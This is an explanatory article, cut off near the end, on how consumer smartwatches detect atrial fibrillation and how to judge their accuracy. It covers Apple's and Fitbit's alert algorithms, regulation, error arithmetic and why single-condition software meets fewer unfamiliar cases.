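# Atrial fibrillation detection on consumer smartwatches: accuracy, regulation and the effect of a narrow scope

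## Atrial fibrillation and how a heart-rhythm test is judged

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a disorder in which the heart's upper chambers beat chaotically, making the pulse irregular, with no pattern. It is the most common sustained disturbance of heart rhythm and raises the risk of stroke. Several companies, including Apple and Samsung, sell smartwatches that check for AF, and regulators have authorised such features as medical software since 2018. The software searches a signal from the wrist for AF alone and does not attempt a general diagnosis.

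Smartwatches have detected AF very accurately in studies. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 17,349 patients, found that the watches flagged AF 95% of the time when it was present and correctly gave no alert 97% of the time when it was absent, based on pooled results. The remaining questions are how well the watches work in ordinary use and how much of their success comes from looking for only one condition. A device that only has to recognise AF should meet fewer unfamiliar cases than software meant to diagnose anything, but the evidence may or may not support that argument.

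### What goes wrong in the heart

A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the sinoatrial node, a group of cells in the right upper chamber (atrium). The impulse spreads evenly across both atria, which squeeze blood into the lower chambers (ventricles). It then passes through the atrioventricular node to the ventricles, which pump the blood to the lungs and the body.

AF disrupts the first of these steps. The joint guideline of the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA, 2023) traces it to stray impulses, most often from the veins that bring blood from the lungs into the left atrium, and to impulses that circle through scarred tissue. The atria then fire 300 to 500 times a minute without coordination. The atrioventricular node cannot pass on that many impulses. *Atrial Fibrillation* (Bhattacharya and Shahnawaz, 2021) compares the node to a filter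 that lets some impulses through at uneven intervals, so the ventricles contract unevenly and the pulse at the wrist is uneven too.

AF therefore shows up in two ways on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. There is no P wave, the small bump that precedes each normal beat as the atria contract, and the spacing between beats has no pattern. A person with AF can still have a steady pulse, however, if the atrioventricular node blocks all the impulses and the ventricles produce a slow, regular rhythm of their own.

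AF can cause a stroke when a clot forms in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch on the left atrium. In normal rhythm the pouch contracts and empties. *Left atrial appendage morphology and hemodynamics* describes how, in AF, the organised contraction stops and blood swirls and stagnates in the pouch, where it can clot. If the clot breaks loose, it may block an artery in the brain, causing an ischaemic stroke. Inflammation, damage to the lining of the atrium and changes that make the blood clot more readily also contribute, according to *Left atrial appendage occlusion*.

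Estimates of how much AF raises the risk of stroke differ by a factor of two. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) gives a 2.3-fold risk of ischaemic stroke, and ACC/AHA give a 2.4-fold risk of stroke of any kind. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a British screening trial, gives a fivefold risk. One likely reason for the lower figures is that most of the observational studies, as the ESC notes, mix patients who take anticoagulants with patients who do not. Anticoagulants, which hinder clotting but increase bleeding, cut the risk of stroke by about two-thirds in people with clinically detected AF and other risk factors, according to the AMALFI protocol. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Mechanisms and treatment of atrial fibrillation and stroke*, attribute about a quarter of all ischaemic strokes to AF. In roughly one in four patients with an AF-related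 stroke, doctors first discover the AF when the patient arrives at the hospital, which is the main reason for wanting to look for it earlier.

### Why so much of it goes unseen

AF often comes and goes. Doctors call it paroxysmal if it ends within seven days, and most episodes that stop by themselves last less than 48 hours. Persistent AF does not stop by itself. AF is called permanent when the patient and doctor have agreed to stop trying to restore a normal rhythm.

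The number and total length of episodes vary greatly among people with paroxysmal AF. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, a randomised trial of a system called Pulsewatch in older adults after a stroke, recorded AF in 6 of 90 participants over 14 days. One of the six had two episodes, 16 minutes in total. Another had 5,012 episodes, which added up to more than 28 hours. None of the six had an episode as long as half an hour. Cardiologists call the share of monitored time that a person spends in AF the AF burden.

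Many people with AF have no symptoms, though estimates of the share vary. The ESC reports that 90% of patients with AF describe some symptoms, such as palpitations, breathlessness or fatigue, while *Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation in Contemporary Clinical Practice* found no symptoms in 33.7% of 997 registry patients. Both figures come from people with a diagnosis, and people usually see a doctor because of symptoms, so the share without symptoms among all people with AF is probably larger. The ACC/AHA cite an estimate that about 11% of AF cases in the United States in 2015, some 591,000, were undiagnosed.

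Even patients who know they have AF often misjudge when they are in it. Bhattacharya and Shahnawaz cite a study of patients with symptomatic paroxysmal AF in whom episodes of fast atrial rhythm without symptoms were 12 times as frequent as those with symptoms. Conversely, in several studies with implanted monitors, between 45% and 79% of the symptoms patients reported occurred when the monitor showed no AF.

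AF can be harmful even when it is silent. ESC finds no relation between symptoms and later stroke or death. In the registry, patients without symptoms had fewer serious events than those with symptoms (8.4 against 12.1 per 100 person-years), but they also started with less heart failure and high blood pressure. Separately, brief AF that only a long-running device picks up carries a lower risk of stroke than AF that a doctor finds in a clinic, and nobody yet knows how much AF burden makes the risk serious.

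A standard ECG at a clinic lasts ten seconds. It will show persistent AF, which is there all the time, but is unlikely to catch paroxysmal AF. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rhythm Monitoring Strategies in Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, Diederichsen, Haugan and colleagues (2020) followed 590 people who had risk factors for stroke but no known AF. Each had a small monitor under the skin that recorded for more than three years. The researchers simulated shorter tests by randomly sampling these records, which contained 20,110 episodes of AF. A single ten-second ECG found 1.5% of the people with AF. Two 30-second ECGs a day for two weeks found 8.3%, one full day of continuous recording 11%, and 30 days 34%. Among people whose ten-second ECG showed no AF, about a third had it at some point.

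If a person is in AF for a fraction *b* of the time, a check at a random moment has a probability *b* of catching it, and *n* independent checks have a probability 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n* of catching it at least once. If everyone with AF in that study had been in AF 1.5% of the time, 28 checks would have found about 34% of them. The simulation gave 8.3% because a few people have most of the AF, and it clusters on certain days. For the same reason, three separate 24-hour recordings found more AF than a single 72-hour recording.

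Trials with real patients support this. ESC reviews several in people aged 65 and over, in which a single rhythm check found no more AF than usual care did. In *Intermittent vs continuous electrocardiogram event recording for detection of atrial fibrillation*, 269 participants in a screening study used two devices over the same period. The continuous recorder found AF in 15 of them. The intermittent ECG found it in 5, all of whom the continuous recorder had also identified. A watch could help because people already wear one for months.

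### Two signals and a reference

One of the two signals a watch can record is the pulse, which it measures with light using photoplethysmography (PPG). A lamp on the back of the watch shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much light returns, which varies as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. PPG can run in the background without any effort from the wearer. But it does not record electrical activity in the atria, so the software has to infer AF, mainly from the uneven spacing of the beats.

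The other signal is a single-lead ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity between two points. The wearer touches the watch with the other hand, which closes a circuit across the chest, and keeps still for 30 seconds. The trace shows the electrical beat and, if it is clean enough, whether P waves are present. It covers only the half-minute the wearer chose, so, like the ECG at the clinic, it can miss atrial fibrillation that comes and goes.

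According to ESC, a single-lead ECG can establish the diagnosis of AF once a physician has read it, but AF suggested by PPG has to be confirmed with an ECG. The usual 30-second minimum for a single-lead ECG recording is a convention, and ESC acknowledges that the evidence for it is limited.

Researchers measure a watch's accuracy by comparing it with a reference ECG, a medical recording that experts read. The reference may be a 12-lead ECG, which views the heart from twelve angles for a few seconds, a patch or portable recorder that the patient wears for days, or an implanted monitor. The choice of reference limits what a study can show. *Are Wearable ECG Devices Ready for Hospital at Home Application?* describes a trial of three watches against a 12-lead ECG, with 100 patients in normal rhythm and 100 in persistent or permanent AF. The trial excluded patients with pacemakers or with atrial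 flutter, a related but more orderly rhythm. Such a trial tests whether the software can identify a rhythm present at the time of the test. Only a long recording can show how much AF that comes and goes the same watch would catch in a month of wear.

Recordings from implanted monitors need expert review as much as those from watches do. *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* found that the device's own software flagged AF in all 39 patients who had it and in 16 of the 96 who did not.

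### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Comparing a test with a reference sorts people or recordings into four groups. Pulsewatch is a good example because its numbers are small. Cardiologists read ECG patch recordings from 85 participants who had also worn the watch.

| | AF on the reference ECG | No AF on the reference ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Watch flagged AF | 3 | 4 |
| Watch did not flag AF | 2 | 76 |

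Sensitivity is the share of people with AF whom the test flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without AF whom the test does not flag, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 3 of 7, or 43%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. PPV is calculated from the top row, which includes people with and without AF, so it also depends on how common AF is among the people tested.

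The trial included only five cases of AF, so its estimate of sensitivity is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%. The watch's overall accuracy, the share of all 85 people whom it classified correctly, was 92.9%. Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a test for a condition that most people do not have, since a watch that never flagged anybody would have scored 94.1% in this trial (80 of 85).

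The table has no place for recordings that the software leaves unclassified. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes an early study of the Kardia Band, an ECG strap for the Apple Watch, in 100 patients who were waiting for treatment to restore their normal heart rhythm. The software could not read 57 of the 169 recordings, and its sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 84% apply only to the rest. Counting the unreadable recordings as misses would give a much lower sensitivity, so a reader needs to know how each study counted them.

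### Recordings, episodes and people

The same device tested on the same patients can have very different scores depending on whether researchers count recordings (or short segments of a long recording), episodes of AF, or people.

A person's chance of getting a false alarm can be much higher than the error rate per recording. If a test wrongly flags 1% of recordings from a healthy heart, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 independent recordings is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A specificity of 99% per recording can therefore mean that most healthy wearers eventually get a false alarm, unless the software waits for several irregular readings before alerting them. Real errors are seldom independent, though. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports on 200 people who wore a Garmin watch and a portable ECG recorder for 24 hours. Specificity was 86.8% per five-minute segment and 88.6%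 per person. A day has 288 such segments, so if the false flags had occurred at random, almost everyone would have had at least one. Either the false flags came from a small number of people, or it took more than one flagged segment to count a person as having AF.

*Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor in patients*, a study of an implanted monitor, reports PPV for one set of recordings as 99.3% by duration, 76.3% by episode and 92.3% by person. Nearly a quarter of the reported episodes were false, but they were short compared with the real ones and so added little to the total time. PPV also depends on how it is averaged. In the implanted-monitor study with 39 AF patients, it was 79.9% over all episodes together and 69.1% as an average over patients, because patients with many real episodes dominate the first figure.

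Some researchers doubt that such scores are enough for a device that people wear continuously. *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection* (2023), a review of PPG software, argues that the scores divide a continuous record into separate segments and don't show the course of the disease over time. It proposes also judging the software on AF burden.

A smartwatch also misses any AF that occurs while it is off the wrist. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* compared Apple's background alerts with implanted monitors in 30 people over six months. Eleven people had AF while wearing the watch, and it alerted 8 of them, a sensitivity of 72% per person. It detected 21 of the 35 episodes of an hour or longer that occurred during wear, a sensitivity of 60% per episode. PPV was 95.5% per episode and 100% per person, so the one false alert must have gone to someone who also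 had real AF. These figures exclude the time when the watch was off. The monitors recorded 70 episodes in total, half of them while the watch was off, and five more people had AF only at those times. When these are included, the watch found 21 of 70 episodes and 8 of 16 people with AF.

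## How a watch turns a pulse into an alert

In the six-month study with implanted monitors, Apple's background notification feature missed 14 of the 35 long AF episodes that occurred while people were wearing the watch. This is probably partly because the feature samples the pulse for one minute at a time, hours apart, and alerts the wearer only after finding an irregular pulse in several samples.

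The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the feature in September 2018. Its file on the decision, available online as Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, describes most of the steps, and a technical paper by Apple (2020) describes some of the others.

### From light to heartbeats

For PPG, the Apple Watch uses green lights and light sensors called photodiodes. Blood absorbs green light, so less light reflects back to the photodiodes when a heartbeat sends more blood under them. Dark skin pigment also absorbs green light, and the watch compensates by adjusting the brightness of the lights, the sensitivity of the photodiodes and the sampling rate.

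The watch's software looks for AF by measuring the interval between each pulse and the next. A series of these intervals is called a tachogram, and in Apple's feature it lasts one minute. Measuring the intervals requires the time of every pulse, whereas displaying a heart rate requires only a rough count of pulses per minute. The sensor can pick out individual pulses only when the wearer is still.

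The average pulse rate is not enough to detect AF, as two made-up series of five intervals between beats show. A regular pulse might give intervals of 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78 seconds, while a pulse in AF might give 0.62, 1.04, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.70 seconds. Both average 0.80 seconds, or 75 beats a minute. One common measure of irregularity is the root mean square of successive differences, which is calculated by subtracting each interval from the next, squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is 0.025 seconds for the regular pulse and 0.31 seconds for AF, about 12 times as much.

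However, a high value does not prove AF. A healthy heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as they breathe out, so its intervals also vary, but in a pattern. Apple therefore tested the feature on people breathing deeply. Apple also tested it in a moving car, during hand tremors and with poor blood flow to the wrist, according to Innolitics.

In 2018 the watch tried to record a tachogram about every four hours, depending on the wearer's activity. Apple later gave the interval as two to four hours, with two hours as the baseline. Even at two-hour intervals, the software examines less than 1% of the day. The wearer cannot start a reading.

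A reading must contain a minimum number of pulses, but the FDA blacked out that number in the public version of its file. The software discards readings with too few pulses without showing them, so a day with no usable readings looks the same to the wearer as a day of normal ones. It then classifies each usable reading as "irregular" or "not AF", with no separate class for a pulse that is irregular for some other reason.

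### Five out of six

According to Apple, an irregular tachogram makes the watch sample more often. It takes further tachograms whenever the wearer is still enough, as often as it can but at least 15 minutes apart. The watch alerts the wearer only if five of six successive tachograms, counting the first, are irregular within 48 hours. If two are not irregular before that, the cycle ends and the watch goes back to sampling every two hours.

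The alert appears on the watch and the phone, and encourages anyone without an AF diagnosis to seek medical care. Wearers can look up the times of the irregular tachograms that led to the alert, but not the results of cycles that ended without one.

If each tachogram has a probability *p* of looking irregular, and the readings are independent, the probability that at least five of six look irregular is 6*p*^5(1 − *p*) + *p*^6. If the software misreads 5% of normal tachograms as irregular, a set of six triggers a false alert about 1.8 times in a million. If a lasting condition raises the probability of an irregular reading to 0.9, a set of six triggers an alert about 89% of the time. The table compares this rule with looser and stricter ones. It also includes a heart that produces an irregular reading half the time, perhaps because of frequent extra beats.

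| Irregular readings required | Normal pulse (*p* = 0.05) | Frequent extra beats (*p* = 0.5) | Lasting AF (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 26% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.22% | 66% | 99.9% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 0.0086% | 34% | 98% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 0.00018% | 11% | 89% |
| All 6 | 0.0000016% | 1.6% | 53% |

Requiring all six would make false alerts even rarer, but a set of six would miss lasting AF almost half the time. Requiring only four would detect nearly all lasting AF but produce about 48 times as many false alerts.

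A watch has many chances to make a mistake, though. If it takes a reading every two hours, or about 4,380 a year, a 5% error rate means that about 219 readings a year would start a confirmation cycle in a healthy wearer. An alert then needs four more irregular readings before two that are not irregular, which has a probability of *p*^4(5 − 4*p*), or 30 in a million. About 0.7% of healthy wearers would therefore get a false alert in a year. Without the confirmation rule, each of them would get one about every two days. Repeated readings also help detect lasting AF, because a cycle that has started ends in an alert 92% of the time, and if it fails, another can begin within hours.

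These figures assume that the readings are independent, which they may not be. A jolt of the wrist spoils one reading, but frequent extra heartbeats may continue all day and cause the same error in repeated readings. Apple's test results suggest that this happens. Of 57 people who received an alert while wearing an ECG patch, 12 had no AF on the patch, and 11 of those 12 had another arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm).

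### Why short episodes escape

Five readings at least 15 minutes apart take at least an hour, so a single episode of AF shorter than that cannot trigger an alert. The watch can also miss longer episodes, because the first reading may come up to two hours after the episode begins. To collect five irregular readings in an episode of *L* hours, the watch must take the first within *L* − 1 hours of the start. If the wearer stays still and the software makes no mistakes, the probability of an alert is (*L* − 1)/2 for episodes of one to three hours, which is 25% for an episode of 90 minutes and 50% for one of two hours. An alert becomes certain only when an episode lasts three hours, or five hours if the watch samples every four hours. Movement and misread tachograms lower all of these probabilities.

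In principle, several short episodes can together trigger an alert, because the five irregular readings may come from different episodes within the 48 hours, as long as no more than one reading in between looks normal. In the Pulsewatch trial, no participant had an episode as long as half an hour, so no single episode it recorded could have triggered Apple's alert.

Brief AF carries a lower stroke risk than longer episodes, so it is uncertain how much missing it matters for health. A rule that caught more brief AF would also give more false alerts.

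### The neural network in version 2.0

Apple calls its 2018 classifier proprietary and has published little about how it measured irregularity. In October 2021 the FDA cleared version 2.0 of the feature, which replaced that classifier with a convolutional neural network, according to Innolitics' *IRNF App*.

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train the network to recognise AF instead of writing a rule for it. They give it recordings with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the errors. In a convolutional network, the early layers consist of small filters, each covering a few neighbouring values. The program slides every filter along the recording and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs.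 For instance, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 would turn a list of intervals into the successive differences used in the example above. Training can produce that filter or more useful ones. Later layers combine the responses into a score, and the software classifies the tachogram as AF if the score passes a threshold.

Apple developed the network with more than 3 million pulse recordings from over 2,500 people. They included AF, normal rhythm, the variation that comes with breathing, and extra beats. Apple divided the data into four sets with the same mix of rhythms and demographics:

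- The training set served to adjust the weights.
- The validation set determined when to stop training and where to put the threshold.
- The testing set allowed regular checks during development.
- The sequestration set stayed unused until Apple had locked the model, and then provided a last test.

The last set is there because a network can fit the quirks of its training data so closely that it does worse on new recordings. Developers who keep checking their work against the same test set can also gradually fit their choices to it.

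Poorly dividing data into training and test sets can make a network look much better than it is. In *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*, Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues (2025) used a collection of more than 500,000 short PPG recordings from 175 people. The original division spread AF unevenly among the sets, which had inflated the published accuracy. The researchers divided the data again, with each person in only one set, and compared several kinds of software. Convolutional networks given the raw signal detected AF best, ahead of models that relied on hand-made measures of irregularity. This supports Apple's choice only indirectly, because Apple's software classifies tachograms, which leave out the shape of the pulse wave. The new test set also contained just 24 people.

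Apple also ran both versions of its feature on the same sensor data. According to Innolitics, version 2.0 was no worse than the earlier version in sensitivity or specificity. That was enough for clearance, but it does not show that the network improved detection.

### What may have changed since

Apple trains each version of the network and locks it before release, so the network does not learn from the people who wear the watch. Since July 2023, Apple has been able to make some changes without asking the FDA again, under a plan that the agency approved in advance and that Innolitics reproduces. Apple may retrain the network on more data, as long as its structure stays the same. It may also change the threshold, the number of irregular tachograms that an alert requires, or the 48-hour window.

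Every change has to pass a test against version 2.0. The test covers sensitivity and specificity for changes to the network, but the public summary lists only positive predictive value for changes to the confirmation rule. A stricter rule that missed more atrial fibrillation could therefore apparently pass.

Apple must announce such changes in its instructions for use. In the July 2023 revision of its *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use*, Apple tells wearers only that the feature confirms an irregular rhythm "on multiple readings", and its support page gives no number either. In July 2026, Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Instructions for Use (IFU)* still listed version 2 as current. Five of six is therefore the last rule Apple is known to have published, and whether it still applies is unclear.

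Apple (2026) announced the Series 12 and Ultra 4 watches in September, with new sensors and larger green lamps. They measure heart rate every five seconds and heart rate variability, the variation in the intervals between beats, as often as every five minutes. Apple says it now measures variability 24 times more often than before, which implies that earlier watches measured it every two hours. Apple's 2020 paper gives the same baseline interval for tachograms, which the watch then used both to measure variability and to check for AF. The new watches could therefore supply the AF software with far more readings.

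There is no evidence so far that the AF alert on the new watches uses more frequent sampling. The announcement mentions no change to the alert, and Apple's product page for the Series 12 only lists the feature. The FDA's advance approval does not list more frequent sampling among the permitted changes. RegDataLab's *Apple, Inc*, a May 2026 list of clearances, shows none for the notification feature after July 2023, but it predates the new watches.

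If readings were five minutes apart, five irregular ones would take only 20 minutes, so the same rule could catch much shorter episodes. There would also be 24 times as many chances to start a false cycle. Readings that close together are more likely to be affected by the same disturbance, which would make the confirmation less reliable.

### Fitbit's method

Fitbit, a Google-owned maker of fitness trackers and smartwatches, obtained FDA clearance for a similar feature in April 2022. Its devices also use light to measure the intervals between pulses, but they collect tachograms throughout periods of stillness or sleep, according to the FDA file at Innolitics. Apple's feature can also take readings at night if the wearer keeps the watch on, but each reading lasts only a minute. Movement easily disrupts optical readings, so Fitbit's approach benefits from the hours a sleeping person stays still.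 However, AF that comes on only during an active day is harder to catch this way.

Fitbit's classifier runs on the company's servers. The device stores the pulse data until it can send them, and the alert then appears in the phone app, at most once every 24 hours. This delay matters little for a screening tool, though it would be a serious flaw in an emergency alarm. Fitbit's software classifies each tachogram as showing signs of AF, showing no signs of AF, or "unanalyzable". Apple's 2018 software discards poor signals before classification. Neither system notifies the wearer when a signal is too poor to analyze.

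### The ECG app and the option not to answer

An alert should be followed by an ECG, which many watches can record. On Apple's watches, the wearer opens the ECG app and holds a finger on the crown, the small knob on the side, for the 30-second recording. The software then calculates the average heart rate and classifies the rhythm.

The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2018, gave one of three results: sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), AF or inconclusive. According to the file at Innolitics, a recording had to be regular to count as sinus rhythm, with a rate of 50 to 100 beats a minute and fewer than four extra beats. A recording could be classified as AF at a rate of up to 120. Version 2, which Apple describes in its 2020 paper, raised the upper limit to 150 and added more specific results.

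| Recording | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, 50 to about 100 beats a minute | Sinus rhythm | Sinus rhythm |
| Regular, about 100 to 150 | Inconclusive | Sinus rhythm with high heart rate |
| AF, 50 to about 100 | AF | AF |
| AF, about 100 to 120 | AF | AF with high heart rate |
| AF, 121 to 150 | Inconclusive | AF with high heart rate |
| Any rhythm below 50 or above 150 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
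| Other rhythm within the limits | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Poor signal | Inconclusive, with a note about the poor reading | Poor recording |

The old limit excluded some people the app was meant to help. AF often makes the heart race, and someone in AF at 130 beats a minute would have received an inconclusive result. That result came with a message advising people to talk to a doctor if they got it repeatedly or felt unwell.

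Designers choose when the software returns an inconclusive result. A wrong "sinus rhythm" result may reassure someone who needs treatment, and a wrong "AF" result may lead to needless tests, whereas an inconclusive result often takes the user only another 30 seconds. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as an inconclusive one, the software should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. But a person with a slow heart may get an inconclusive result every time, which makes the app of little use to them. About one in eight recordings in Apple's 2018 study were inconclusive.

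The app can also avoid mislabelling rhythms it was not designed to identify by leaving them unclassified, but how often it does so depends on the rhythm. In Apple's tests of version 2, the software left unclassified 94.8% of recordings with a heart rate outside the limits and 92.5% of recordings of bigeminy, in which every second beat is an early extra one. With frequent extra beats from the ventricles, it left only 48.8% unclassified and labelled 24.1% of the rest as AF, or about 12% of all such recordings. The software can enforce a heart-rate limit just by counting beats, but to exclude an irregular rhythm that resembles AF, it first has to distinguish that rhythm from AF.

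## Why a single-condition device meets fewer unfamiliar cases

Apple's ECG app labels some recordings with frequent extra beats as AF because the two rhythms look alike. Software that diagnoses many diseases can make this kind of error with each of them, and it will also encounter diseases that its developers never included. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution if cases of its kind were absent or rare in the data used to train and test the software. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) warn in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that software can get such cases wrong with no sign of a problem.

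The argument for a narrow scope is that a device looking only for AF meets fewer unfamiliar cases and makes fewer mistakes on them. How far this holds depends on what makes a case unfamiliar.

### Four kinds of change

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify changes by following the path from a disease to a recording. For a watch, let *y* be the correct diagnosis, *z* the state of the wearer's heart and body, and *x* the recording. The disease affects the body, and the body produces the recording, so

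P(*x*, *y*, *z*) = P(*y*) × P(*z* | *y*) × P(*x* | *z*).

Each factor can differ between the training data and real use, and the list of diagnoses can also be incomplete. That gives four kinds of change:

- The signal changes when the same heart produces a different recording, for instance because of a new sensor or a loose strap. This alters P(*x* | *z*).
- The people change when hearts with or without AF behave differently from those in the training data. A child's heart, for example, beats faster than an adult's. This alters P(*z* | *y*).
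- The prevalence changes when AF is more or less common among users than it was in the data. This alters P(*y*).
- A condition has no label when *y* is a disease that is missing from the system's list. Hong and colleagues give the example of software that outlines COVID-19 damage on lung scans and then receives a scan of bacterial pneumonia.

A change in prevalence can lower a test's positive predictive value (PPV) even if every recording looks familiar. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* pooled 11 studies with 4,241 participants, of whom 47% had AF. At that prevalence, a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97% has a PPV of 97%. If only 1% of the people tested have AF, the same test has a PPV of 24%.

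*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) emphasises that the remedy depends on the kind of change. A developer who knows how common the disease is among the new users can correct for prevalence with a formula. Castro and colleagues see no guarantee that the software will work at all for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

In practice, several things often change at once. *Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation* describes a neural network that detected AF from Apple Watch data with 98% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity in patients awaiting treatment to restore a normal heart rhythm. Among outpatients who reported having AF, both figures were just under 68%. Both the recordings and the patients differed between the two groups. Some of the drop may also come from errors in the reference data, because people do not always report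 their own AF correctly.

### The argument for a narrow scope

The argument rests on seven premises, which address different kinds of change:

1. There is one known sensor. The maker knows how its lamps and photodiodes behave, so the signal varies less than it would if the software accepted recordings from any device. The software also never receives the wrong type of input, such as a CT scan in place of an X-ray.
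2. AF has one main signature in the pulse, the irregular spacing of the beats. Tachograms record nothing else, so differences in the signal or between people matter less if they affect only the shape of the pulse wave.
3. There is one question, whether the rhythm is AF. Every other condition belongs under "not AF", so no condition lacks a label.
4. A quality check discards poor recordings, which removes many changes in the signal.
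5. The software may leave a recording unclassified. This helps with unusual signals and unusual hearts, and to some extent with other rhythm disorders.
6. The maker excludes some users, which limits changes in the people and can also affect prevalence. Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, describe such exclusions as a common way to deal with unfamiliar data.
7. A doctor confirms the result. This makes no case more familiar, but it limits the harm from false alerts, including the many that occur when AF is rare. In the Apple Heart Study, a large study of the notification feature, an alert led to a video consultation and an ECG patch by post, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*.

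The most important factor is probably that AF software answers only one question, whether a rhythm is AF. A skin classifier trained on 26 conditions will be wrong if it assigns one of them to a patient with a 27th. AF software can correctly classify a rhythm that was absent from its training data, because "not AF" is the correct answer for every rhythm except AF. It would misclassify such a rhythm only if it resembled AF.

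A single-condition device's advantage in accuracy is partly due to how errors are counted. A person with a different, dangerous rhythm disorder may get a correct "not AF" result and no help. That result counts as a success in a study of AF detection, but missing the same disorder would count as an error in a study of a broader system.

Leaving cases unclassified works least well for diseases absent from the training data, which is where a broad system needs it most. Hong and colleagues report that a popular method for spotting unfamiliar images works well on the wrong type of image but poorly on new diseases. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested detection on photographs of skin conditions absent from their software's training data. Their best detector rated a case with an unseen condition as more unusual than a case with a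 familiar one 83% of the time. With a threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly, it missorted 61% of the other. Newer models may do better, but the task is hard because a rare rash can look much like a common one.

Apple's ECG app has a milder form of the same problem, since it recognises an out-of-range heart rate far more reliably than it does frequent extra beats. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* notes that unclassified recordings also create work for physicians, who have to read them.

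Confirmation by a doctor also misses some errors, because it happens only after an alert or a worrying ECG. If an unfamiliar signal causes the watch to miss AF, nobody reviews the mistake.

### Adding up the errors

The total error rate of a system combines its errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases:

*E* = *f* × *e*₁ + *u* × *a* × *e*₂

Here *f* is the share of cases that are familiar, and *e*₁ is the error rate on them. The unfamiliar share is *u* = 1 − *f*. The software answers a fraction *a* of the unfamiliar cases, and *e*₂ is its error rate on those it answers. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the software answers every familiar case, and the formula does not count an unclassified case as an error.

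Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use a similar formula for safety-critical software in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They set the error rate on cases outside the intended scope to 100%, because there are endlessly many such cases and nobody can test a representative sample. In their example, a car has to recognise German stop signs and may miss at most 0.2% of them. If the car is outside the software's scope 0.05% of the time, perhaps because it has crossed into France, those cases account for a quarter of the permitted errors, and the developers have to show a failure rate below about 0.15% within the scope.

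Kläs and colleagues also explain why the fraction *a* is hard to measure. A satellite position shows whether the car has left Germany, so engineers can estimate how well that check works. They cannot do the same for a program that detects unusual images, because they have no representative collection of such images. A heart-rate limit is like the position check, while recognising an unfamiliar rhythm is like detecting unusual images.

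The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe real products. A narrow and a broad system each misclassify 5% of familiar cases and leave half of unfamiliar cases unclassified. For the narrow system, 4% of cases are unfamiliar, and it misclassifies 40% of the ones it answers. For the broad system, 20% are unfamiliar, which is roughly the share of cases outside the 26 most common conditions in the skin data that Roy and colleagues used. The broad system misclassifies every unfamiliar case it answers, because the correct diagnosis is not on its list.

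| Per 1,000 cases | Narrow system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 960 | 800 |
| Errors on familiar cases | 48 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar cases left unclassified | 20 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar cases answered | 20 | 100 |
| Errors on unfamiliar cases | 8 | 100 |
| Total errors | 56 | 140 |

The broad system makes 2.5 times as many errors as the narrow one, but both would have a 5% error rate on a test of only familiar cases. Giving the broad system either of the narrow system's advantages would close most of the gap. If only 4% of its cases were unfamiliar, it would make 68 errors. If 20% were still unfamiliar but it was wrong on only 40% of the ones it answered, it would make 80.

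Better detection of unfamiliar cases would also reduce the broad system's errors. If the system left 90% of these cases unclassified, it would make 60 errors, almost as few as the narrow one. But 180 people in 1,000 would then get no answer, compared with 20.

The narrow system can lose its advantage too. If 20% of its cases were unfamiliar and it answered all of them, it would make 120 errors. A watch could come close to these conditions if many of its wearers had other irregular rhythms and the software seldom left those rhythms unclassified.

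### The cost of testing each condition

Developers can make unfamiliar cases familiar by collecting more data and testing the software on them, but the cost rises quickly with the number of conditions and their rarity. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed to estimate sensitivity:

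*n* = *z*² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / (*L*² × *P*)

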